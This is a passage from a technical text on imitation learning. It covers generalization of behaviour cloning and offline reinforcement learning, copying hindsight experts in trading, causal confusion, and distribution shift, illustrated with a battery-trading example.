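Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. For any learner, there is an environment in which the expected shortfall in return is at least proportional to |S|/N, with a further factor for the horizon. This holds even if the learner can query the expert during N runs of its own, as in DAgger, because those runs can also miss states.

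They find that randomness in the expert's actions is a smaller obstacle. Suppose a policy takes each action as often as the expert did in that state and picks at random in unrecorded states. The error in its estimates of the expert's probabilities falls only with the square root of the amount of data. But its expected shortfall in return falls almost in proportion to 1/N, because in recorded states its random choices have the same consequences on average as the expert's. The memorising network that matched the operator only 68% of the time might therefore lose little money.

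A real battery's state includes temperatures and prices, which almost never repeat exactly. If only exact matches counted, the missing mass would be close to 100%. Any useful policy therefore has to treat similar states alike. How well a neural network does this has to be tested by experiment.

### New game levels and new shopping requests

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies in environments that were absent from their training logs. One test used Procgen, a collection of 16 two-dimensional video games whose levels are generated by a program. For each game, they trained an expert with ordinary reinforcement learning for 25 million steps on 200 levels, then logged one million steps of its play on the same levels. They trained policies on this log, chose their settings on 50 other levels and tested them on levels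 not used for either. They compared behaviour cloning with three batch reinforcement learning methods and two transformer-based methods, which also take earlier steps of the game as input. The table gives average returns in five games for cloning and conservative Q-learning, a batch method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data.

| Game | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, new levels | Conservative Q-learning, training levels | Conservative Q-learning, new levels |
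|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.48 | 8.26 | 8.58 | 7.22 |
| Heist | 7.78 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 0.44 |
| Maze | 9.00 | 4.46 | 7.34 | 3.04 |
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 26.36 | 22.42 |

On new levels, cloning lost 13% of its return in CoinRun and 69% in Heist. These losses resemble a sampling gap, since the same generator produced the old and new levels. But they don't measure that gap alone, because each policy played the levels itself and its mistakes affected what came next.

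On new levels, cloning beat all three batch reinforcement learning methods in 12 of the 16 games, although some of the leads were within the variation between training runs. It also beat all three in 12 games when half of each log came from a weaker version of the expert that earned half the return. Batch reinforcement learning usually has an advantage with such mixed data, and it matched or beat cloning in most games when training and testing used the same single level. The expert had itself trained on only 200 levels, yet on average it outperformed all six methods on new ones. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the expert had learned from a wider range of states because it collected its own data.

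Two further experiments tested the variety and the amount of data separately. The first kept the log at one million steps and raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. Returns on training levels hardly changed, but returns on new levels rose and the gap narrowed for every method. The second kept the number of levels at 200 and increased the log from one million to ten million steps. Returns rose slightly and the gap stayed about the same. The comparison is imperfect because the experts in the first experiment had also trained on more levels and may have played more consistently across them.

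The second test used WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products, where the policy must buy an item that fits a written request. The policies were trained on 398 human demonstrations and tested on 500 new requests. Cloning again had the highest average score, and its score dropped only a little on new requests. Longer training improved every method's results on the training requests but worsened them on new ones, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

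Later work supports the finding about variety. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), more data from the same tasks in a simulated robot warehouse improved results on those tasks but not on held-out ones, while adding new tasks helped more.

Mediratta and colleagues blame batch reinforcement learning's worse performance on its avoidance of actions missing from the data, which can leave it with a poor choice in an unfamiliar state. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) began the theoretical study of such methods in new environments. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, then showed that deliberately low value estimates need not be harmful in themselves. They trained networks on such estimates for a simulated robot arm. When the estimates were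 too low by the same amount in equivalent positions, the policy scored 0.99 in new positions. When the errors differed between equivalent positions, it scored 0.68, although both policies were perfect in training.

### More varied trajectories

Every remedy for overfitting relies on an assumption about situations missing from the log. Collecting more varied trajectories relies on the weakest assumption, which is that future situations will resemble some of those collected.

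*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured the benefit of more numerous and varied demonstrations in more than 15,000 real-robot runs. People demonstrated tasks such as placing a computer mouse on its mat, in up to 32 environments with a different object in each. The shortfall from a perfect score in new environments with new objects fell roughly as a power of the number of environment–object pairs. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair, the mouse policy scored 0.933 out of 1. The fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs.

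More demonstrations of a single task can still help a great deal if they vary. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, taught a robot arm to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The balls were in new positions for each demonstration. A policy called ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations, 18 after 50 and 37 after 100. After 200 it succeeded in 35, which is not a measurable change from the result after 100.

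Logging the battery every five minutes instead of every hour would give twelve times as many rows but hardly any new situations. Another year of operation, or a log from a different site with a similar operator, would add more new situations.

### Weight penalties, dropout and simpler policies

A *weight penalty* adds a cost for large parameters to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

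A larger λ increases the penalty for bending the policy to fit individual rows. This helps if the expert's actions change smoothly with the state, but it can blur a sharp rule, such as never discharging below a 20% charge. *Dropout* switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so the policy cannot depend on any one internal feature. This relies on several features carrying the same information.

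Dropout was not enough to prevent overfitting in Procgen. Mediratta and colleagues trained a transformer version of cloning with dropout, switching off 10% of units, and the policy's return in Miner still fell from 11.10 on training levels to 1.53 on new ones. They did not test the same policy without dropout, so the effect of dropout is unknown. They also stopped training once the return on validation levels had not improved for ten passes through the data. A company without a simulator could decide when to stop by measuring the policy's agreement with the expert on held-out days, although the robot study of scaling laws found that held-out action error often did not track real performance.

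A simpler policy class reduces |Π|, the number of candidate policies, in the bound of Foster and colleagues. With a 50-day log, going from a million candidates to a thousand lowers the right-hand side from 0.34 to 0.20. Keeping the million candidates and adding 35 days to the log would lower it by the same amount. Using a simpler class also assumes that it still contains the expert's rule. If it doesn't, some disagreement will remain however long the log is.

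A policy's parameter count does not reliably predict whether it will overfit. In the warehouse experiments, results on both training and held-out tasks improved as models grew from 116,000 to 13 million parameters. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, small, medium and large versions of the network that generates actions scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 in new environments.

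### Data augmentation

*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of recorded states, as Pomerleau did with shifted road images. It assumes that the designer knows how each alteration affects the correct action. Weltevrede and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that has to move from the edge of a circle to the centre. They used a log from one starting point, added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and tested from starting points all around the circle. The table gives the average test returns of a batch reinforcement learning method, out of a maximum of about 1.

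| Source of the log | No augmentation | Rotated copies as extra data | Penalty for inconsistent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Poor policy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The last column comes from training on the original data with a penalty whenever the network's output differs between a state and its rotated copy. The penalty enforces the symmetry directly, even where the recorded actions are poor.

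The arm's symmetry is exact and known in advance, which is rare. For the battery, if the company doubled all the prices in a logged row and kept the operator's action, that action could be wrong. The best hours to buy and sell would stay the same, but battery wear would cost as much as before, so some trades that were not worthwhile at the old prices would become profitable.

### Ensembles and averaged weights

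In an *ensemble*, the company trains several policies from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Averaging helps if part of the error comes from chance in training. If the errors of K policies have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies that variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. With five policies and ρ = 0.6, the factor is 0.68, and adding more policies cannot bring it below 0.6. All the policies learn from the same log, so averaging cannot supply an action for a situation the log doesn't cover.

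Averaging a single network's weights over successive training steps is related to ensembling but takes less compute. Cowling found no measurable benefit from it. One set of policies succeeded in 33 of 50 attempts with averaged weights and 34 of 50 without, though these numbers are compatible with a difference of 15 percentage points in either direction.

### Pretrained representations

A network can also start from weights learned on other data, on the assumption that what it learned there will help with the new task. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a robot policy for pouring water scored 0.90 in new environments when its image-processing part had first been trained on a large collection of photographs. The same design without pretraining scored 0.03. The score was 0.00 when the pretrained weights stayed fixed, so they also had to adapt to the task.

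This advantage can shrink as demonstrations accumulate. Cowling compared ACT, in which only the image encoder was pretrained, with π0.5, a large model pretrained on data from many robots:

| Demonstrations | ACT, successes in 40 | π0.5, successes in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

π0.5 was clearly better with 12 and 25 demonstrations. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 could be due to chance, and π0.5 might have improved with longer training, because Cowling used the same number of training steps for every amount of data. The choice of weights to adapt mattered even more. The π0.5 results in the table come from training the whole part of the model that generates actions. Training only small add-on matrices, 0.07% as many weights as the full model has, led to 4 successes in 110 attempts. In a small trial, a tenfold higher learning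 rate raised the successes of this restricted version from 0 to 5 in 10, which suggests that it had fitted the demonstrations too loosely rather than too closely.

An encoder trained on photographs is no use for a battery policy whose inputs are prices, charge levels and weather. The company could instead pretrain on logs from other batteries if their operators respond to prices similarly.

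## Experts who know more than the policy, and cues that mislead it

A longer and more varied log reduces overfitting, but it can't supply information that the policy's inputs leave out. Some experts decide with knowledge the policy will never have, such as tomorrow's prices. The inputs can also contain a misleading cue, which predicts the expert's actions in the log but stops predicting them once the policy chooses the actions.

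### A ceiling on agreement

A *hindsight expert* is a program that chooses its actions after seeing how events turned out. Suppose one trades a share every day, buying (+1) if the price will rise tomorrow and selling (−1) if it will fall. The policy sees only today's data, and the best possible forecast from those data gets the direction right 53% of the time.

A large network can still memorise the log and match 100% of the training labels. On later days no policy can match more than 53% on average, because matching this expert more often would mean beating the best possible forecast. In general, with o for what the policy observes and a_E for the expert's action, the highest possible agreement is

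$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_a P(a_E = a \mid o)\Big]$$

The memorising network does not reach this ceiling. Like the network that memorised the battery operator's random choices, it does worse on new days, agreeing with the expert only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time. Agreement would fall from 100% to about 50% even if the market did not change, and nearly all of that fall would appear in the sampling gap. More data could raise agreement on new days to at most 53%.

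Training with squared error creates another problem. When today's data favour a rise, the expected squared error of an action a is

$$0.53\,(1-a)^2 + 0.47\,(-1-a)^2 = 1 - 0.12a + a^2$$

The expected error is smallest at a = 0.06, which is almost no position. It is 1.88 for buying a full unit and 1 for doing nothing. But if the price moves by €1 a day, the full position earns an average of 6 cents a day, while the position of 0.06 earns about a third of a cent. A policy that estimates the probability of each action and takes the more likely one would buy the full unit.

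The more predictable the expert's hidden information is, the closer a copied policy can come to the expert's performance. Yin and colleagues' battery controllers copied a program with perfect foresight and still achieved most of its savings, probably because daily patterns in demand and sunshine are easier to forecast than share prices.

Even the policy that agrees most often with a hindsight expert can be a bad one. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give the example of a sailor who must choose a route before knowing the wind:

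| Wind | Probability | Duration, route 1 | Duration, route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 |
| West | 51% | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

The hindsight expert's labels record which route was faster, but not by how much. The expert takes route 1 whenever the wind is from the west, so a clone that always takes route 1 agrees with it 51% of the time, the highest rate possible. But that clone's trips take almost three times as long on average as those of a clone that always takes route 2.

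### Trading policies that copy an expert

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning and Imitation Learning for Model-free Control on Financial Time-series*, tested hindsight experts on two sets of daily prices: gold, oil, the dollar and corporate bonds from 2006 to 2022, and eight commodity futures from 1990 to 2023. They split each set chronologically into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. The expert saw future prices, while the copying policy saw only past data and received a higher reward the closer its positions were to the expert's. The plain learners used the same reinforcement learning algorithms (TRPO, PPO and A2C) but optimised the portfolio's return directly. The table gives the mean test return in per cent and its standard deviation over 50 retrained models.

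| Algorithm | Four assets, plain | Four assets, copy | Commodities, plain | Commodities, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 29.4 ± 51.7 | −1.8 ± 19.5 | −12.8 ± 38.9 | −0.9 ± 3.2 |
| PPO | 29.4 ± 51.7 | 3.5 ± 29.2 | 4.2 ± 64.2 | −24.8 ± 79.8 |
| A2C | 9.4 ± 33.6 | 1.2 ± 40.2 | 9.6 ± 66.7 | 0.1 ± 4.7 |

The copies earned less than the plain learners in five of the six comparisons. Plain TRPO and PPO have identical entries, which suggests that one is a misprint. The plain learners did not do well either, since a simple portfolio with regular rebalancing returned 91% on the commodities.

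On the commodities, the A2C copies took almost no position, so their returns stayed close to zero. The distance-based reward may explain this. Suppose the expert is long or short by one unit in all eight contracts, and the policy can predict each direction correctly 53% of the time. The policy's distance from the expert is √8, or about 2.8, if it holds nothing, and about 3.8 on average if it takes all eight positions. Holding nothing therefore earns the higher reward. Koh and colleagues themselves argue that hindsight labels remove the randomness from the training targets, along with most of the useful signal. They tried adding random noise to the expert's actions, but it made no statistically meaningful difference.

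Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) later had more success with hindsight labels in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*. They trained a policy to decide when to close a bet that the S&P 500 share index will stay calm. To make this bet, a trader sells two options, one that pays the buyer if the index rises above a set level and one that pays if it falls below that level. Every half hour, the policy either holds the position or closes it. For each past position, the hindsight expert picks the closing time with the highest profit after costs. The policy learned these choices on data from 2016 to 2023, using 17 variables known at the time of decision, and then traded on unseen data from January 2024 to June 2026.

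| Closing rule | Total return in test | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every position to expiry | 11.56% | 0.44 |
| Copy of the hindsight expert | 35.57% | 1.60 |
| Copy, then reinforcement learning | 37.54% | 1.70 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.18% | −0.10 |
| Hindsight expert itself | 373.02% | 6.31 |

The copy earned $1,830 per position on average, less than a tenth of the expert's $19,261, but its return was three times that of holding to expiry. The evidence that reinforcement learning improved the copy further is weak. One statistical test on matched positions gave a p-value of 0.027 and another gave 0.321, and with one contract per position the advantage shrank to 0.45 percentage points.

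Several differences could explain why hindsight labels worked better here. The policy estimates the probability that closing is right, so its uncertainty does not average out into a position near zero. The time left to expiry and the profit so far may predict a good closing time better than past prices predict tomorrow's price. Part of the gain may come from closing earlier, since the copy held positions for 10.5 trading days on average instead of 18.2. A rule that closed every position after five days lost 2.12%, but the comparison did not include one that closed them after about ten days. The test period contained no long market crisis, which is when this kind of bet loses most.

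*AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement from reinforcement learning after imitation. Its system trades cryptocurrency futures every hour and first learns to copy an expert, a trading strategy that uses only past data. From November 2024 to December 2025, the copy earned 27.79% a year after fees, and its largest fall from a peak was 29.10%. Reinforcement learning raised the return to 51.38% and reduced the largest fall to 12.81%. Return divided by largest fall was 0.96 for the copy, 1.73 for the expert and 4.04 for the final policy. Copying therefore lost part of the expert's performance even though the expert had no knowledge of the future.

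Imitation was still necessary, because reinforcement learning from a random start lost 75% a year. The expert did not have to be good, since a policy copied from a short-term trend-following rule lost money at first but became profitable after reinforcement learning. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that imitation supplies plausible combinations of positions, whose rewards are then useful to compare.

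Neither study shows how to stay close to an expert, because reinforcement learning rewards profitable departures from the expert's actions.

### Cues that work only while the expert is in charge

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is on in most braking frames, and a network can predict braking from the light alone. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that waits for the light never starts to brake, even for a pedestrian. This is *causal confusion*, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes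 the link between light and braking to a common cause, the hazard on the road, which the model leaves out.

The expert's previous action is a cue of the same kind, and a policy can often infer it from two consecutive observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* with a car at a traffic light. Suppose a driver brakes for 50 frames at a red light and accelerates for 50 frames after it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 99 of the 100 frames. One that reads the colour of the light correctly 95% of the time is right in 95, so training favours repetition.

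The mistake does not show up on held-out drives, or on drives from a later year if the driver still brakes and accelerates in long stretches. D1, D2 and D3 are all 1%. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so after braking in the first frame it brakes in all 99 that follow. The driver would have accelerated in the last 50, so D4 is 50% and the feedback gap is 49 points.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) reports that some cars driven by cloned policies in a simulator stopped and never moved again, which the paper calls the inertia problem. In most logs, a stopped car is still stopped a moment later, so low speed predicts that the driver won't accelerate. The problem became more common as training data was added. More hours of similar driving contain more restarts, but also more moments when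 the misleading cue predicts the driver's action correctly.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from an earlier study that show the same conflict between predicting the expert's actions well and driving well. Two policies had identical networks, but one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
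| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on every measure. De Haan and colleagues also produced this effect deliberately by adding the previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared on the screen as a small number. The policies that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the policies without it or never matched them. In Pong, they had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points.

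To test for repetition, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. In six simulated robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with an error about 3 times lower for one robot and nearly 40 times lower for another. A clone could also be more predictable because it smooths out the expert's random variation. But the robots whose actions became more predictable also tended to earn less reward, and some clones controlling a running robot never started to move. The energy company could run a similar check by counting how often its policy switches between charging, holding and discharging, and comparing the count with the operator's.

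Two groups of researchers agree on why the policy fails but describe the problem differently and propose different remedies. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the problem is covariate shift caused by feedback, and that describing it in terms of causes is confusing because past actions do affect the states a policy faces. They propose measuring the shift and correcting for it, which requires knowing which states the policy will reach. De Haan and colleagues instead look for the inputs that cause the expert's decisions, which requires a way to test each input.

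### When history reveals hidden context

A single camera image does not show how fast other cars are moving, so a policy given no history would lack this information, though it would be the simplest option. History can also reveal facts that the expert knew and the policy did not. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied when a policy can learn such facts during a run.

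Their simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one and pulls it 80% of the time, and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. After each pull, a signal indicates success or failure, but it is wrong 30% of the time. The policy isn't told which lever is correct and has to infer it from past pulls and signals.

A policy fitted to the expert's log learns, correctly, that the expert's pulls are strong evidence about the correct lever. In use it applies the same inference to its own pulls. With c for the correct lever, a for the pulls and o for the signals, it calculates

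$$P_{\text{offline}}(c \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\,P(o_i \mid a_i, c)$$

The factor π_E is correct for the expert's pulls, but it should be left out for the policy's own pulls, because the policy chooses them without observing c.

Suppose the policy starts by pulling lever 1 at random and the signal indicates failure. If lever 1 were correct, the expert would pull it with probability 0.8 and the signal would indicate failure with probability 0.3, which gives a product of 0.24. For each of the other four levers, the product is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The policy therefore gives lever 1 a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 4 × 0.035), or about 63%. Without the expert's action probabilities, π_E, it would be 0.3/(0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10%. The policy treats its own random pull as evidence of what the expert knows, and this outweighs the failure signal. It will probably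 pull lever 1 again and treat that pull as further evidence that lever 1 is correct.

In simulations with these settings, the offline policy kept pulling its first lever and was right in only one run in five, even after 2,000 pulls. A policy that left out the factor π_E eventually matched the expert. When the expert made more mistakes, the offline policy succeeded over a wider range of signal noise, because the expert's log was then more like the policy's own behaviour.

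Swamy and colleagues prove that a policy that uses history can eventually perform as well as the expert on average if three conditions hold. The observations must gradually reveal the hidden fact, early mistakes must be recoverable, and training must use runs by the policy itself. Training on a fixed log cannot meet the last condition without a simulator or further access to the expert. Their guarantee for training on the policy's own runs depends only on how large the policy's errors remain in the long run. The guarantee for offline training adds up all the errors, including the early ones, and in some problems no better guarantee is possible.

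Swamy and colleagues report results in line with the theory from two simulated robots. Each robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew at the start. One policy could observe whether it was above or below the target, and the other learned the target at step 200. Adding the last five steps of history lowered the average return of behaviour cloning. History caused no such sharp drop with DAgger, which trains on the policy's own runs, and the policy eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it.

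Adding history to the policy's inputs helps only if that history contains information about the hidden fact. In the share-trading example, the expert uses tomorrow's price change, which is new every day, so adding past days raises the ceiling above 53% only if they improve the forecast of that change. History is more likely to help when an operator knows that the battery must keep a reserve all week, because the operator's first decisions that week help predict the later ones.

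Recent evidence suggests that past actions can be a useful input when training accounts for the policy's own behaviour. In a 2026 experiment with AllocFlow, the policy also received its current holdings, which depend on its earlier trades. The ratio of its return to its largest fall rose from 4.04 to 4.59, and its daily trading volume fell from 1.98 to 1.38 times its capital. This version's training went beyond imitation, so the result doesn't show that a purely offline clone could use the same input safely. Researchers also ran a controlled test of history inputs in OCBench in 2026.

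### Removing or testing misleading cues

If the designer knows which input is misleading, the simplest remedy is to remove it. Covering the dashboard solves the brake-light problem and loses almost no useful information, while removing all history also loses the speeds of other cars. The battery policy doesn't need the operator's previous action as an input, but it does need the current charge. If the charge from an hour ago were also an input, the previous action could be inferred from the two.

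Wen and colleagues kept the history but tried to remove what it revealed about the previous action. One network turns the observations into an internal summary e_t, and another chooses the action from it. A third network, the adversary, tries to guess the previous action from the summary and the expert's current action. Training adjusts the summary to make the adversary fail, which in effect maximises the uncertainty

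$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

The adversary receives the current action a_t because the previous action overlaps heavily with it, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. Once the adversary has a_t, the information the two actions share gives it no further help, so training does not penalize the policy for keeping that information.

This method needs only the log, and Wen and colleagues report that it performs significantly better across several simulated robot tasks. Swamy and colleagues object that offline methods of this kind cannot have strong guarantees because they never observe the policy's own mistakes, so success in simulation may not carry over to real problems.

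A simpler method randomly hides inputs during training. De Haan and colleagues found that this helped in their two control tasks, but in only one of the three Atari games. Their own method trains a single policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then tests subsets by *intervention*, running the policy on them and recording its reward. This identified the true causes in both control tasks within tens of runs. In one of those tasks, another imitation method, which compares the policy's whole runs with the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to reach the same reward.

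An intervention can also be a question to the expert. If the expert's action stays the same whether the brake light is on or off, the light does not cause the action. Such questions worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. Each input also has to represent one separate thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one task, the score fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with questions.

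Neither kind of intervention is possible with a fixed log alone, but the energy company has a simulated battery. Its battery policy has six inputs, and the previous action would make seven, so the company could use the simulator to compare all 2⁷ = 128 subsets of inputs on recorded prices. The final test would need price data that wasn't used to choose the subset.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) takes another approach, giving the network extra information about what matters. It trains one part of the network to predict whether the car should move or stop, and another part then produces the driving commands. This greatly reduced the number of cars that never restarted, but some still got stuck at traffic lights. In heavier traffic, the movement of other vehicles could prompt a stalled car to restart.

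In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human experts looked during demonstrations and trained the network to focus on the same parts of the image. In Atari games, the method's improvement over behaviour cloning was about 179% larger than the other methods' improvement, and in a driving simulator it was 76% larger. A company can't add gaze data to an existing log, and it would learn little from the gaze of an operator who decides from a table of prices.

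### Limiting the expert to what the policy will know

None of these methods helps if the expert relies on information that is missing from the policy's inputs. A human driver may react to a car horn, for example, while the log contains only video. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) uses this example and provides an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible when the expert and the policy observe different things. The designer has to supply the algorithm with a diagram of what influences what. If the battery operator sometimes acts on phone calls from the grid company, the simplest solution is to record the calls and give the policy the same information.

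When the expert is a program, the company can restrict the information it uses instead. The share-trading program could buy whenever today's data favour a rise, rather than whenever the price will actually rise. A policy could then match it 100% of the time instead of 53%. This removes the noise from the labels, so the policy needs fewer examples and has less to memorise. The policy would be no more profitable than one that takes the likelier hindsight action, since both would make the same trades. The restricted expert is also much weaker than the original, because its forecasts are wrong 47% of the time.

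In the sailing example, restricting the expert also changes the decision. Sinclair and colleagues score each action by its average result over many recorded futures. For the battery, the company would take every recorded sequence of later prices and calculate the best profit possible after charging now and after holding now. The restricted expert takes the action with the higher average. In symbols, with ξ for the future prices, s′ for the next state and r for the immediate reward, it maximises

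$$Q^{\dagger}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,r(s,a,\xi) + \text{best later reward from } s' \text{ given } \xi\,\big]$$

For the sailor the averages are 74.5 and 26.5, so this expert takes route 2.

These averages are too optimistic because they assume perfect foresight after the first action. This does no harm if every action is overrated equally, but waiting can be overrated more. Holding a battery's charge now appears to keep every later option available, and the calculation assumes that those options will be used perfectly. Sinclair and colleagues show that this bias is small in several problems of allocating limited resources, but they also construct problems where the resulting loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

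They tested the approach on assigning virtual machines to servers in a data centre. In simulation, the better of two policies trained on these averages used 4.33 fewer servers than a standard rule, close to the maximum saving of 4.96 possible with full knowledge of future requests. Three ordinary reinforcement learning methods did slightly worse than the rule. On data from five real server clusters over 44 days, the savings ranged from 0.02 to 3.20 servers and were statistically significant in three clusters. Like replaying recorded prices, the method works only where decisions don't affect outside events and the company can simulate the consequences of those decisions, so it suits the battery but not a car in traffic.

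## Changes in the world or the expert between periods

The period gap, 12 points in the invented figures, appears because the battery's third year differs from its first two. Overfitting, missing information and misleading cues would make the policy disagree with the expert even if the third year were exactly like the first two.

### Four kinds of change

In covariate shift, some states become more common while the operator responds to them as before. Suppose the third year has a cold winter with many hours of very high prices, which were rare in earlier years. The policy learned from few examples of such prices, so it copies the operator's response to them badly.

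The same action may have a different effect in a later period. An ageing battery might return only 75% of the energy it takes in, down from 90%. Buying a megawatt-hour at €80 and selling the returned energy at €100 per megawatt-hour used to earn €10 and now loses €5. An operator who notices stops making such trades, but the policy continues because its inputs don't include the battery's efficiency. If the operator doesn't notice, the policy's trades still match the operator's, and both lose money.

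Sensors or record-keeping may change. The company might install a charge meter that reads 10 percentage points too high, or start logging times in a different time zone. The operator reads the battery's own display and acts as before, but the policy receives wrong inputs. The recorded actions can also change, such as when the log starts recording the power the battery delivered instead of the power the operator ordered. D3 can then rise even though neither the operator nor the policy behaves differently.

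Finally, the operator may follow a new rule. After an expensive power cut, the operator starts keeping at least 20% of the charge in reserve. The policy still sells the last 20%, as the operator would have done a year earlier.

Whether the policy is wrong in this last case depends on which version of the operator the company wants to match. The policy is out of date if the reserve is now a requirement, but it may be the better guide if the operator gave up a good rule after one bad month. The amount of disagreement is the same either way, so the company can instead replay the third year's prices under both rules and compare the profits, including the expected cost of power cuts.

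An optimisation program also follows a new rule when someone changes its settings. Yin and colleagues' expert is a program that weighs electricity costs against battery wear, and the price of a replacement battery determines how much wear counts. With the price set to zero, the program produced a zigzag schedule with frequent charging and discharging, while a high price led to a smoother schedule with fewer actions. A clone trained before such a price change would keep following the old pattern.

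A rule can also change gradually. *Context factors in clinical decision-making*, a review, notes that new guidelines often take several years to reach routine practice. A hospital's log from those years mixes decisions made under the old and new guidelines, so a clone may learn a blend that no single doctor follows. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) treats the way an expert's behaviour changes over time as something to learn.

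### Separating changed states from a changed rule

Let p(s) and q(s) be the frequencies of state s in the training period and the later period, with the expert in charge in both. Let R₁(s) and R₂(s) be the policy's average disagreement with the expert in that state in each period, measured on data the policy did not train on. The period gap then has two parts:

$$D_3 - D_2 = \underbrace{\sum_s \big(q(s)-p(s)\big)R_1(s)}_{\text{changed states}} + \underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\big(R_2(s)-R_1(s)\big)}_{\text{changed rule or unrecorded causes}}$$

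To calculate them, the company needs the average of R₁ over the later period's states. No period provides this average directly, because it combines new states with the old rule. The company can estimate it from held-out rows from the training period by giving each row the weight w(s) = q(s)/p(s). *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) sets out the underlying identity, which is that the weighted error on old data equals the error on new data if only the frequencies of the states have changed.

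Suppose the battery has only two kinds of state, hours with normal prices and hours with very high prices:

| Hours | Share, training period | Share, later period | Disagreement, training period | Disagreement, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prices | 90% | 70% | 6% | 6% |
| Very high prices | 10% | 30% | 36% | 56% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 9% | 21% |

A normal hour gets a weight of 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, and a high-price hour gets 0.30/0.10, or 3. The reweighted disagreement is 0.70 × 6% + 0.30 × 36% = 15%. So 6 of the 12 points come from high-price hours becoming more common, and the other 6 come from disagreement within those hours rising from 36% to 56%. More data from high-price hours in the first two years could have reduced the first 6 points, but only data from the third year can reduce the other 6.

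The split depends on the order of the calculation. At the old mix of hours, the rise from 36% to 56% would have added only 2 points, leaving 10 for the changed states. The two answers differ because the rule changed in the same hours that became more common. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the two rules on a shared distribution of only those states that occur in both periods. If high-price hours make up 20% of that distribution, the changed rule accounts for 4 points and the changed states for 8.

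Real states take too many values for the company to count how often each one occurs, but it can instead train a classifier to predict which period a state comes from. If both periods supply the same number of rows, a state's weight is the predicted probability of the later period divided by that of the earlier one. For high-price hours, these probabilities are 75% and 25%, which again gives a weight of 3.

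### Where the test fails

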